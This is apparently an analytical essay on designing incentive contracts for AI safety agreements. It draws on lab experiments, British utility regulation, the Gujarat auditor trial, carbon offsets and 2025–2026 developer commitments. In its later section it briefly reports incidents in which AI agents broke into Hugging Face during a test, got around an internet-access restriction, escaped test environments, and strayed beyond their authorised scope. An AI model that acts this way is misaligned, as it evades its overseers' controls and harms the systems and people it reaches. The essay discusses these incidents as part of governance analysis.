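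In the first version, 71% of sellers offered a menu, compared with 37% in the second. Of the 74 menus in the first version, 66 had prices at which self-interested buyers of the two types would choose different goods. Of the high-type buyers who saw a menu, 80% bought A. Of the low-type buyers, 64% bought B, 8% bought A and 28% bought nothing.

The prices were much lower than predicted. The average menu priced A at 58 and B at 23. Sellers who offered a menu earned about 31, and those who offered only A earned about 30. Sellers seem to have cut their prices because they expected buyers to turn down a lopsided deal. When a computer that always took the more profitable option replaced the human buyers, 46% of menus were close to the theoretical optimum. Only one seller with a human buyer had offered such a menu.

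A regulator should therefore probably expect to pay more than the calculated rent. Learning more about a developer might also leave the regulator worse off. In the second version, high-type buyers refused 7% of offers when the seller did not know their type and 21% when the seller did, because sellers who knew they faced a high type often asked for more. A regulator that learned that safety costs a developer little could likewise ask for too much and be refused.

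Sellers in the experiment had an easier task than a regulator because they knew both valuations of each good and the probability of each type. A regulator has to estimate the equivalent numbers for AI developers. Buyers who refused also got nothing, whereas a developer that refuses an agreement may still benefit from its rivals' safety work.

### Menus for British utilities

Power lines, gas pipes and water mains are local monopolies, so a regulator decides years in advance how much each company may collect from its customers. But each company knows its own costs better than the regulator does. Ofgem, which regulates Britain's energy networks, responded in 2004 with a menu that it later called the Information Quality Incentive.

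A company submitted a forecast of its spending, and the ratio of that forecast to Ofgem's estimate determined the company's option. A low forecast gave the company a larger share of any later saving or overspend, along with extra income. A high forecast gave it a larger allowance but a smaller share.

The example below has the same structure with simpler numbers. The company bears the stated share of its actual costs, customers reimburse the rest, and the company also receives a fixed payment.

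| Company's forecast | Share of costs it bears | Fixed payment | Profit if costs are 100 | Profit if costs are 120 | Profit if costs are 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 52 | 12 | 4 | −4 |
| 120 | 30% | 41 | 11 | 5 | −1 |
| 140 | 20% | 28 | 8 | 4 | 0 |

The company earns most by forecasting its costs correctly, whatever they are. A company with costs of 100 earns 12 if it forecasts 100 and 8 if it forecasts 140. The honest forecast also gives it the strongest reason to cut costs, because it keeps 40p of each further pound it saves.

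The consultancy Cambridge Economic Policy Associates (CEPA) evaluated the results for Ofgem in its *Review of the RIIO Framework and RIIO-1 Performance* (2018). RIIO is the framework for setting network charges, and RIIO-1 was its first round of eight-year price controls. Most companies were on course to spend less than their allowances, and they had generally improved their performance against output targets. CEPA took this as a sign of greater efficiency, but it had at most four years of data and did not verify the information Ofgem and the companies supplied.

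Some of the profit had little to do with efficiency. Britain's safety regulator had given gas companies more discretion over replacing old iron mains, but Ofgem's allowances still assumed the earlier, more expensive approach. Allowances for the prices of labour and materials also turned out too generous, which added between 0.4 and 0.8 percentage points to returns on equity in gas and in electricity transmission. In Scotland, companies received money for connecting new power stations and kept part of it when the stations were delayed or cancelled.

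In slides for a workshop on business plans and spending incentives, Ofgem (2018) raised the concern that companies had submitted forecasts above the costs they expected, and said this had led it to reassess the menu. An incentive-compatible menu is supposed to make such forecasts unprofitable, so either the companies misjudged their own interest or the menu did not work as designed.

The menu rewards honesty only if a company's forecast has no effect on the fixed payments. It could have failed if the regulator had relied partly on company forecasts for its own estimate, because inflated forecasts would then have raised the payments. In the example, a company with costs of 100 would make 15.1 instead of 12 if it forecast 120 and thereby raised every fixed payment by 10%.

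The other weakness is that price controls are repeated. CEPA points out that Ofgem can use the costs it observes in one period to set lower allowances in the next. This benefits customers, but it gives a company that expects it a reason to keep its costs looking high. The one-developer menu had the same problem when the regulator could not commit to ignoring what it had learned.

CEPA also argues that a regulator with less information than the companies will err on the generous side, because it worries more about unsafe networks than about wasted money. An AI regulator would probably feel this pressure even more strongly. CEPA advised Ofgem to assign a team to find ways companies could exploit a proposed scheme before Ofgem adopted it. An AI regulator could do the same at little cost.

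Ofgem replaced the menu in the next round of controls. For electricity distribution, Oxera (2020), an economics consultancy, describes a "confidence-dependent incentive rate" and a separate reward for ambitious, high-quality business plans. Under the first, the share of savings a company keeps depends on how far Ofgem trusts its own cost estimate, and no longer on which option the company chooses.

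Companies disliked the reward for good plans. According to the trade magazine Utility Week, Northern Gas Networks called the assessment "highly subjective" and warned that it could encourage cautious plans, since a company might pay a penalty for an ambition that Ofgem rejected. SP Energy Networks accepted that the old menu had flaws but wanted Ofgem to improve it. The menu had also caused disputes. *British Gas Trading Limited*, the report on an energy supplier's appeal against earlier price controls, has a chapter on a change in the incentive.

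Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, also offered menus for capital spending in its 2009 price review and for total spending in 2014, then dropped them in the 2019 review. Instead of letting companies pick from a published list, it set each company's share of savings and overspends according to how the company's forecast compared with Ofwat's own estimate.

Both regulators had decades of cost records, fairly standard products and several similar companies to compare. An AI regulator would have much less information. CEPA's results for another part of the scheme suggest that this matters. Ofgem let companies with good plans settle early on favourable terms, and CEPA estimates that this probably benefited customers in electricity distribution. CEPA could not tell whether customers benefited in gas or transmission. Its explanation is that early settlement works better where companies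 are easy to compare, because they then compete to settle early.

The utilities' experience does not show how companies behave when they can refuse the whole arrangement, because a network company cannot move its cables elsewhere and does not lose customers to a rival while it negotiates.

### Bargaining over a spillover

When one party refuses a voluntary agreement, either party may still act without it. In *Contracting under asymmetric information and externalities*, Nieken and Schmitz (2023) tested a case in which the informed party may do so. They recruited 320 students at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, paired each with a different partner in each of eight rounds, and paid them according to their results.

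One player, here called the provider, could carry out a project that benefited the other, the payer. The provider was equally likely to gain 6 or lose 10 from the project, and only the provider knew which. The payer's benefit was 14 for half of the participants and 24 for the rest, and both players knew its size. The project always left the two players better off in total. In AI, the provider could be a developer considering a safety measure that would also protect a rival.

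A payer that offers 10 is sure to get the project, while a payer that offers nothing gets it half of the time, when the provider wants to do it anyway. If the project's benefit to the payer is 14, paying leaves 4 and not paying leaves 7 on average, so the payer should offer nothing. If the benefit is 24, paying leaves 14 and not paying leaves 12 on average, so the payer should offer 10. The payer should pay whenever the benefit is at least 20.

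Half of the participants negotiated through a single take-it-or-leave-it offer from the payer. The others had three minutes to exchange messages and binding offers. In theory, if the benefit is the smaller one and neither player may end up worse off on average than without a deal, a provider that would lose 10 can carry out the project at most half of the time under any form of negotiation.

When the project was profitable for the provider, it went ahead in 94% to 99% of cases. The table covers cases where the provider would lose 10.

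| Share of projects carried out | Benefit to payer 14 | Benefit to payer 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Single offer, predicted | 0% | 100% |
| Single offer, observed | 9% | 51% |
| Free negotiation, possible range | 0–50% | 0–100% |
| Free negotiation, observed | 56% | 69% |

A larger spillover made agreement easier, as predicted, but many worthwhile projects still did not happen. Similarly, in the climate model, the first-best outcome is easier to reach when a developer keeps less of the benefit of its own effort.

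Nieken and Schmitz attribute the gap under the single offer to two causes. In 19% of cases, payers offered less than 10, probably by mistake, so the provider would have made a loss by accepting. Providers also rejected 38% of offers of 11, which would have given them 1 and the payer 13. They always accepted 12 or more, so their dislike of unequal deals was mild. The project went ahead more often as participants gained experience, reaching 61% of cases under the single offer and 81% under free negotiation in the last four rounds.

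The messages show how private information hinders agreement. With the smaller benefit, a payment of 12 splits the gain equally if the provider would lose 10. Of the providers that made the first offer and would in fact have profited from the project, 49% also asked for 12. Payers learned to be suspicious and turned down many providers that were telling the truth. Agreement was more likely when a provider said that the project would cost it money and spoke of honesty and trust, and less likely when it argued about fairness.

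AI developers would have lawyers, more time and much more money at stake, which might reduce simple mistakes. They would also have much better reasons for suspicion. The players in the experiment did not compete, so paying the other side did not help a rival, and the software enforced every agreement. The experiment had only two players and one yes-or-no decision, so it cannot show how five companies would agree on different amounts of safety effort.

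### Paying for what would have happened anyway

In the same data, payers with a benefit of 24 paid an average of about 10 to providers that would have gained 6 from the project without any payment. These payments made up about 62% of all the money paid under the single offer and 50% under free negotiation.

As a result, payers earned about 9.9 on average in both settings. They would have earned 12 if they had never paid and providers had carried out every project that was profitable for the providers themselves. The deals increased the players' total earnings, but providers gained more than the total increase, so payers lost. With the smaller benefit, payers in free negotiation earned about 4.5 instead of the 7 they would have earned without paying. These losses help explain how the share of projects carried out exceeded the theoretical limit of 50%, which assumes that payers do not lose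 by taking part. A company that tracked its losses would probably stop paying.

Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, rewarded electricity distribution companies for reducing power cuts, but according to CEPA it based the targets on outdated data. Several companies were already beating the targets when the new price controls began, so they earned rewards out of proportion to any improvement.

The problem is larger in carbon offsets. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, created by the Kyoto Protocol, projects in poorer countries could earn credits for cutting emissions and sell them to polluters elsewhere. A project was supposed to qualify only if it needed the credits to go ahead. In *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2021) studied wind farms in India, looking for farms that received credits even though investors had built less profitable farms without credits.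 They estimate that at least 52% of the approved credits went to projects that would very likely have gone ahead anyway.

Polluters used the credits to justify emitting more, so a credit for a wind farm that investors would have built anyway raised total emissions and wasted money. An AI agreement would run the same risk if it let a developer avoid a safety duty by funding work at a company outside the agreement. A tradable duty that covers every developer avoids this risk because it fixes the total amount of effort.

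A subsidy for safety effort within an agreement also pays for some work that would have happened anyway. At α = 0.65, the most efficient developer in the earlier two-option menu makes an effort of 2 and collects 0.70 in subsidies. It would have made an effort of 1.3 without the agreement, so 0.455 of the subsidy pays for effort the agreement did not cause. The menu's entry fee of 0.517 recovers more than that amount from every developer on the incentive option. A government that copied the subsidy without the fee would repeat the offset scheme's mistake of paying for work that would have happened anyway.

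The alternative is to pay only for effort above a baseline, which requires someone to judge what a developer would have done without the payment. For the wind farms, Calel and colleagues could compare many similar projects with and without credits. A regulator could hardly make such a comparison for AI developers, because there are few of them and their safety plans change quickly.

### Refusing to carry free riders

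In the earlier example with five identical developers, a threat to dissolve the agreement if one refused was not believable, because the other four would gain by continuing. People do not always follow this logic.

In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) let groups of players set up an organisation that would punish any member for not contributing to a common project. Each player first decided whether to join, and the organisation started only if everyone who had joined then voted for it. Members could therefore impose their own minimum-participation rule by voting no whenever too few players had joined.

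Theory predicted that some players would sometimes form an organisation without the others, because even a partial organisation could leave its members better off. Players often set up organisations, which increased contributions and earnings. But players were generally unwilling to start one that let outsiders benefit without contributing, even when its members would have profited.

This makes the threat to dissolve an agreement more believable than self-interest alone would suggest. A developer that expects its rivals to walk away in anger has more reason to sign. But if somebody refuses anyway, the same reaction can destroy a smaller agreement that would have been worth having.

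Companies might well react less strongly. A student who votes no gives up a small sum and may enjoy punishing a free rider, while a company's managers have to explain the lost profit to shareholders. However, AI developers compete, so an outsider can use the money it saves on safety against the members, which gives them a commercial reason to refuse as well. The experiment also had no bystanders who would be hurt if an agreement collapsed.

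### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Nearly all the contracts assume that somebody can observe safety effort. The best field evidence on how to make reports of that effort truthful comes from a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Gujarat requires highly polluting plants to submit a yearly report from a certified private auditor. Each plant normally chooses and pays its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to report whatever the plant's managers want.

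The trial covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers, working with the state's environmental regulator, assigned about half of them at random to a new system for two years. It changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, set high enough to cover the cost of taking measurements.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
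- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat measurements earned more.

The old system produced very poor information. Control plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors probably measured nothing. For particulates, an air pollutant, auditors reported that 93% of control plants met the legal limit, but repeat measurements showed that 59% of the plants exceeded it. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

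The new system made such false reports about 80% less likely. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Some false reporting remained. Under the new system, auditors placed 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, but only 14% of the repeat measurements fell in that range.

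More accurate reports also led plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at control plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimated effect depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings. Limiting the influence of the top 1% of readings cuts it to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

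The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all of the cuts in pollution. This matches how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of its actions against readings more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of those against readings less than 1.5 times the limit. Better audits therefore changed behaviour mainly at plants where an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty.

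The trial did not measure the effect of each of the four changes separately, because every plant in the new system received all of them. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own, but this comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effects could fade if the engineers who repeated the measurements began to collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per plant and costs of $1,300.

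The trial is the closest evidence here to a real safety regime, because it tested an actual regulator and companies with money at stake. Its main lesson is that auditors have a reason to be lenient when their income depends on the company they audit, and this would apply to audits of AI companies too. A central fund and repeat tests would reduce that reason in any industry.

Random assignment would be harder to copy for AI. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants, while only a few organisations can test the most advanced AI models, and some of them may hope for work or jobs from the developers. Engineers can measure particulates in a chimney by a standard method, and a second team should get roughly the same result. Two teams looking for dangerous capabilities in an AI model might reach different conclusions even if both were honest, so a gap between their findings would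 be weaker evidence of a false report. Paying auditors for accuracy would then reward them for predicting the second team's findings, even if both teams missed the danger.

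## What AI developers have signed, refused and done on their own

Since 2025, AI developers have signed a European code of practice, an accord with the White House and a declaration in Paris. None of these agreements pays developers for safety effort or offers a menu of safety levels with a payment for each. The closest things to a reward are less paperwork in Europe and, under some American proposals and one state's pilot scheme, some protection in court. The record is therefore mainly evidence about why developers sign and what happens if they refuse. These are single cases in which many things changed at once, so they can fit or contradict a model but cannot identify causes.

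### Who signed

The EU's AI Act places duties on every company that provides a general-purpose AI model in the EU. The European Commission presents *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* as a voluntary way to show compliance with those duties. Independent experts wrote its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

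About 26 companies initially signed the European Commission's AI code, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. The Commission listed 28 signatories in April 2026, but a later list has only 21. The eight companies missing from the later list are little known, and the Commission does not explain their absence. Meta announced in advance that it would not sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter.

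Six companies signed the one-page White House accord of 29 September 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. They promised internal controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to oversee both.

The Paris declaration followed on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, while Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) counts six countries and ten companies, including Sakana AI. The developers promised to disclose known risks, to support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and to be able to shut their models down. The text allows for "clear incentives" to encourage safety but names none. The French group CeSIA said the declaration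 lacked teeth, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk.

| Company | EU code | White House accord | Paris declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Signed | Not listed |
| Microsoft | Signed | Not listed | Signed |
| Mistral AI | Signed | Not listed | Signed |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | Signed | Not listed |
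| Meta | Refused | Signed | Not listed |
| Nvidia | Not listed | Signed | Not listed |

A company that is "not listed" may never have received an invitation, so Meta's refusal of the code is the only clear refusal in the table. Meta later signed the accord, which, unlike the code, is not backed by a law. This fits the idea that developers sign when they give up little by signing, but Meta may have had other reasons to please the White House.

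A signature reveals little if the agreement requires no more than the company would do anyway, and the accord may come close to that. Many AI developers already have internal safety teams, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The external auditor and the board committee may go beyond what companies would otherwise do. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The White House said they would aim for a first board review by the same date. It is too early to say whether any of this has changed what the companies do.

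### What refusing costs

A developer that refuses to sign the EU code still has to obey the AI Act. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it must prove compliance another way, for instance with a gap analysis comparing its own measures with the code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. The Commission promises to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code.

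According to *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, and it takes commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million. If ignoring a duty saved that company €60 million, obeying would be cheaper only if the company expected more than a one-in-ten chance of the full fine. Signing might reduce the expected fine, but nobody outside the Commission knows by how much.

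This is the closest real example of an agreement with a law as the fallback. Many developers signed, as the theory predicts, because refusing did not free a company from its legal duties. But signing mostly changes how a developer proves its compliance, so the number of signatures is poor evidence of additional safety work.

Meta objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Its refusal implies that it expected signing to be more of a burden than the extra paperwork and scrutiny that come with not signing, but it doesn't show which chapter was the problem. xAI's choice is more informative because it accepted the safety chapter and turned down the other two. It probably objected to the rules on copyright or transparency. If the code had been a single document, xAI might have refused all of it, and an observer might have wrongly concluded that it found the safety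 rules too burdensome.

The fallback also depends on whether the Commission uses its enforcement powers, which it has had only since 2 August 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement.

Companies face no stated penalty for refusing the White House accord. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and that President Trump called it "morally binding". If one company left, the others would presumably carry on. In the climate model, no agreement can raise anyone's effort in that situation without outside money.

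The remaining threat is legislation. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would turn many of the same promises into legal duties, and according to the accord, a law may make sense "over time". A company might sign to show that a law is unnecessary. If that worked, companies would no longer face the threat that had led them to sign.

Cooperation also carries a legal risk that the climate model does not include. The accord's signatories promised to meet regularly to establish standards. Crowell & Moring warns that this may raise antitrust concerns, and reports that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development. A developer willing to slow down if its rivals did may therefore hesitate to discuss it with them.

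In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) reported that smaller AI labs were unhappy in August 2026 about the secrecy of the White House's rules for the most advanced models. The White House had met leading developers to clear up confusion about those rules. A developer needs to read the terms before it can compare signing with refusing.

### A pause that depends on rivals

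Anthropic has published part of what it would do without an agreement. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its own safety requirements, it had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. According to *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

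Under its policy, Anthropic's willingness to pause depends on how close its rivals are. This contradicts the climate model's simplifying assumption that a developer outside an agreement chooses αθ whatever the others do. The policy suggests that much of what a company loses by pausing is its competitive position, and that this loss is small for a company far ahead and large for one in a close race. If so, θ is not fixed, and a regulator's estimate from one year could be badly wrong the next.

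If every developer adopted the same rule, at most one would pause at any time, because only one can have a significant lead. In a close race, none would pause. An agreement that slowed everyone equally could avoid this problem, because no company would lose its position by complying. The policy is therefore some evidence that developers could gain from a shared standard, although it comes from one company's account of itself.

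Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant, without full knowledge of its rivals' unreleased models. The policy change shows how easily a company can withdraw a promise it made only to the public. A rival or government that had relied on the old pledge had no contract to enforce.

### What the pauses revealed

In July 2026, more than 700 AI agents running on two OpenAI models worked together during a test to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). OpenAI then restricted its own work several times. In August it announced a two-week pause in one kind of training, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, after an agent got around a restriction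 on internet access, it announced a broader pause covering its most capable models.

Later that month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

Each decision suggests that OpenAI expected to lose less by stopping than by going on, but an observer cannot tell from it whether the cost of stopping was low. In the earlier formula for effort, c(αv + p), an effort of 1 could come from a developer with low costs (c = 2, αv = 0.5, p = 0), a worried one (c = 1, αv = 1, p = 0), or one under outside pressure (c = 1, αv = 0.5, p = 0.5).

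All three explanations are plausible here. The break-in may have changed OpenAI's own view of the danger. Outside pressure also rose when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an investigation into several leading AI companies. And a model that strays from its assigned task is a flawed product, so withholding it may have cost OpenAI fewer sales than withholding a reliable one.

Withholding the release is stronger evidence of a willingness to bear costs than the two-week pause, because it meant giving up sales indefinitely. A company that cared little about safety could probably have afforded a two-week pause to calm its critics. But outsiders cannot quantify either cost without OpenAI's private sales forecasts.

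Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and cooperating globally in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to the first of these alone, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it, as the news agency ANI reported.

The choice of which steps to take alone fits the theory. A company that lets evaluators in probably gives up some secrecy and staff time, but it can keep building whatever it likes. Slowing down alone would put it behind its rivals, and Amodei left that to a joint effort. OpenAI's quick reply suggests that one company's safety measures can encourage another's, contrary to the usual worry that others will free ride. But both companies had recently reported incidents and faced the same public pressure, so OpenAI might have made a similar offer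 anyway. A pledge to admit evaluators leaves open what they may see and whether they may publish it.

### What regulators do not know

The Commission has begun to ask developers for information they did not volunteer. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests in late August 2026. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, external testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

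The Commission can fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, but it does not reward honesty as a menu of contracts would. The fines encourage honesty only if the Commission has a reasonable chance of discovering the truth. It has some means of checking, because it can run its own evaluation of a model if the information it receives is insufficient.

On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which AI agents had escaped their test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told ECO and other journalists that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires. She said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which were in Europe and which models were involved.

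She also said that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. This is a more serious problem for the theory than concealment. Every menu in the earlier models is designed for a developer that knows its own type and can be induced to reveal it. If the developer has not noticed an incident, paying it for honesty will not produce a report, and a fine for silence punishes ignorance as well as deceit. A regulator would have to reward monitoring as well as truthful reporting.

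Self-reported incidents are an ambiguous measure of safety because a developer that monitors its agents closely may report more of them than a careless one. A contract that paid for low incident counts would give every developer a reason to monitor less closely. Companies' published descriptions of their own safety measures are similarly ambiguous, since they may be accurate and still omit problems that nobody looked for.

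The Paris declaration takes some steps towards making reports easier to compare. Its signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. They also recognised the value of agreeing on how to classify incidents, since incident counts are hard to compare when companies classify incidents differently. The declaration sets no dates for any of these measures.

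### Who checks the developers

Illinois's SB 315 requires safety audits, and Crowell & Moring reports that new California laws in autumn 2026 created a process for validating AI auditors. Validation can keep out incompetent auditors, but a competent auditor may still be lenient towards a client that chooses and pays it, as auditors were in Gujarat before the trial changed their incentives. The White House accord lets the companies hire their own auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Her company sells AI assurance, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.

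*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes a more ambitious scheme. A government would decide what outcomes it wants, such as a low rate of accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. It would check whether they succeed and require AI companies to buy their services. The regulators would compete to find better methods of oversight. Hadfield and Clark argue that legislatures cannot turn their aims into technical rules quickly enough, and that leaving the rules to industry takes value-laden choices away from elected governments. Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies that such regulators would oversee.

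*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme. A developer that meets a private body's standard is protected from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing its models. A developer that declines remains under ordinary liability law. Of the schemes described here, this one comes closest to paying developers for safety effort and to offering them a two-option menu, in which existing law is the option that requires no extra work.

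The value of the protection depends on how well ordinary liability works. Suppose misuse of a model would cause harm of 30, and safety work costing 10 would reduce it to 12. (These numbers are illustrative, not Ball's.) A developer that earns the protection by doing this work pays 10 and owes nothing more.

| Share of the harm that courts collect from the developer | Without the protection | With the protection on offer |
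|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | No safety work | No safety work |
| 33% to 56% | No safety work | Safety work |
| Above 56% | Safety work | Safety work |

The offer raises safety only when courts collect a moderate share of the harm. If they collect very little, the developer has little to fear from lawsuits and will not spend 10 to avoid them. If they collect most of it, the developer would do the work without the offer, so the protection only moves the remaining losses from the developer to the victims. The offer might work better than this if a private body could find safety measures that the developer would have missed, which is part of Ball's case for letting several such bodies compete.

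American legislators have taken up versions of private verification. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a pilot scheme in Connecticut with up to five private verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court without shielding it completely. The FRONTIER Act would instead require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers.

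LawAI objects that under these schemes developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. A verifier with a reputation for strictness would lose customers, so the competition that Hadfield and Clark count on to improve oversight could reward leniency instead.

They reply that the government licenses the private regulators and audits them against the outcomes it has set, so a lenient one should lose its licence. Ball's proposal also includes government oversight and safeguards against a race to the bottom. The reply is fairly convincing for harms that happen often, such as Hadfield and Clark's examples of fraudulent transactions and self-driving car accidents, because a government could soon tell a good regulator from a bad one.

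It is much less convincing for rare disasters. Suppose a strict regulator holds the chance of a disaster to 1% a year and a lenient one allows 3%. The strict regulator would have a 90% chance of a clean record after ten years, and the lenient one would have a 74% chance. The government would usually see two clean records and have no reason to revoke either licence. To catch the lenient regulator, it would have to examine the testing itself, which requires the expertise it hoped to buy.

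LawAI would make liability insurance compulsory instead. An insurer that overlooks a danger loses its own money, so it has a reason to inspect carefully even though the developer chooses and pays it. It could also charge less for safer models, which would reward safety effort. But an insurer has a financial reason to prevent losses only up to the policy limit, which might be 5 when the worst accident would cost 100. Insurers also lack a long record of AI disasters from which to calculate premiums. Insurance therefore seems better suited to frequent, moderate harms, and licensing has the same limitation.

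The conflict of interest is easier to fix than the shortage of evidence. A government could assign and pay the verifiers itself, much as in the Gujarat trial, whether or not it also required insurance.

### Developers outside every agreement

Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris declaration, although the US Treasury secretary joined the discussion. Other developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the most advanced models by about three months on average.

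If that estimate still held, a company that kept a new capability off the market for a year would delay public access to it by only about three months. For the other nine months, it would lose sales to outside developers without keeping the capability from anyone. The estimate is based on general benchmarks, and the lag could be longer for a particular dangerous skill. Open-weight developers may also learn from the leading companies' products, in which case delaying a release would slow them too.

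The European law can reach a foreign developer that wants European customers, but a model that people have already copied is hard to recall. Ball notes that developers of open models often cannot monitor how people use them, and that users can remove the safeguards with little computing power. The Paris signatories acknowledged the second problem but did not commit to a remedy. They also wanted to preserve the benefits of open models for research and safety.

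Ball nevertheless sees a use for rules that cover only the leading developers, because they give a government an early view of capabilities that many more people will soon have. On Epoch AI's estimate, the government would have about three months to prepare after a leading model's release, plus any time it gained by testing the model before release.
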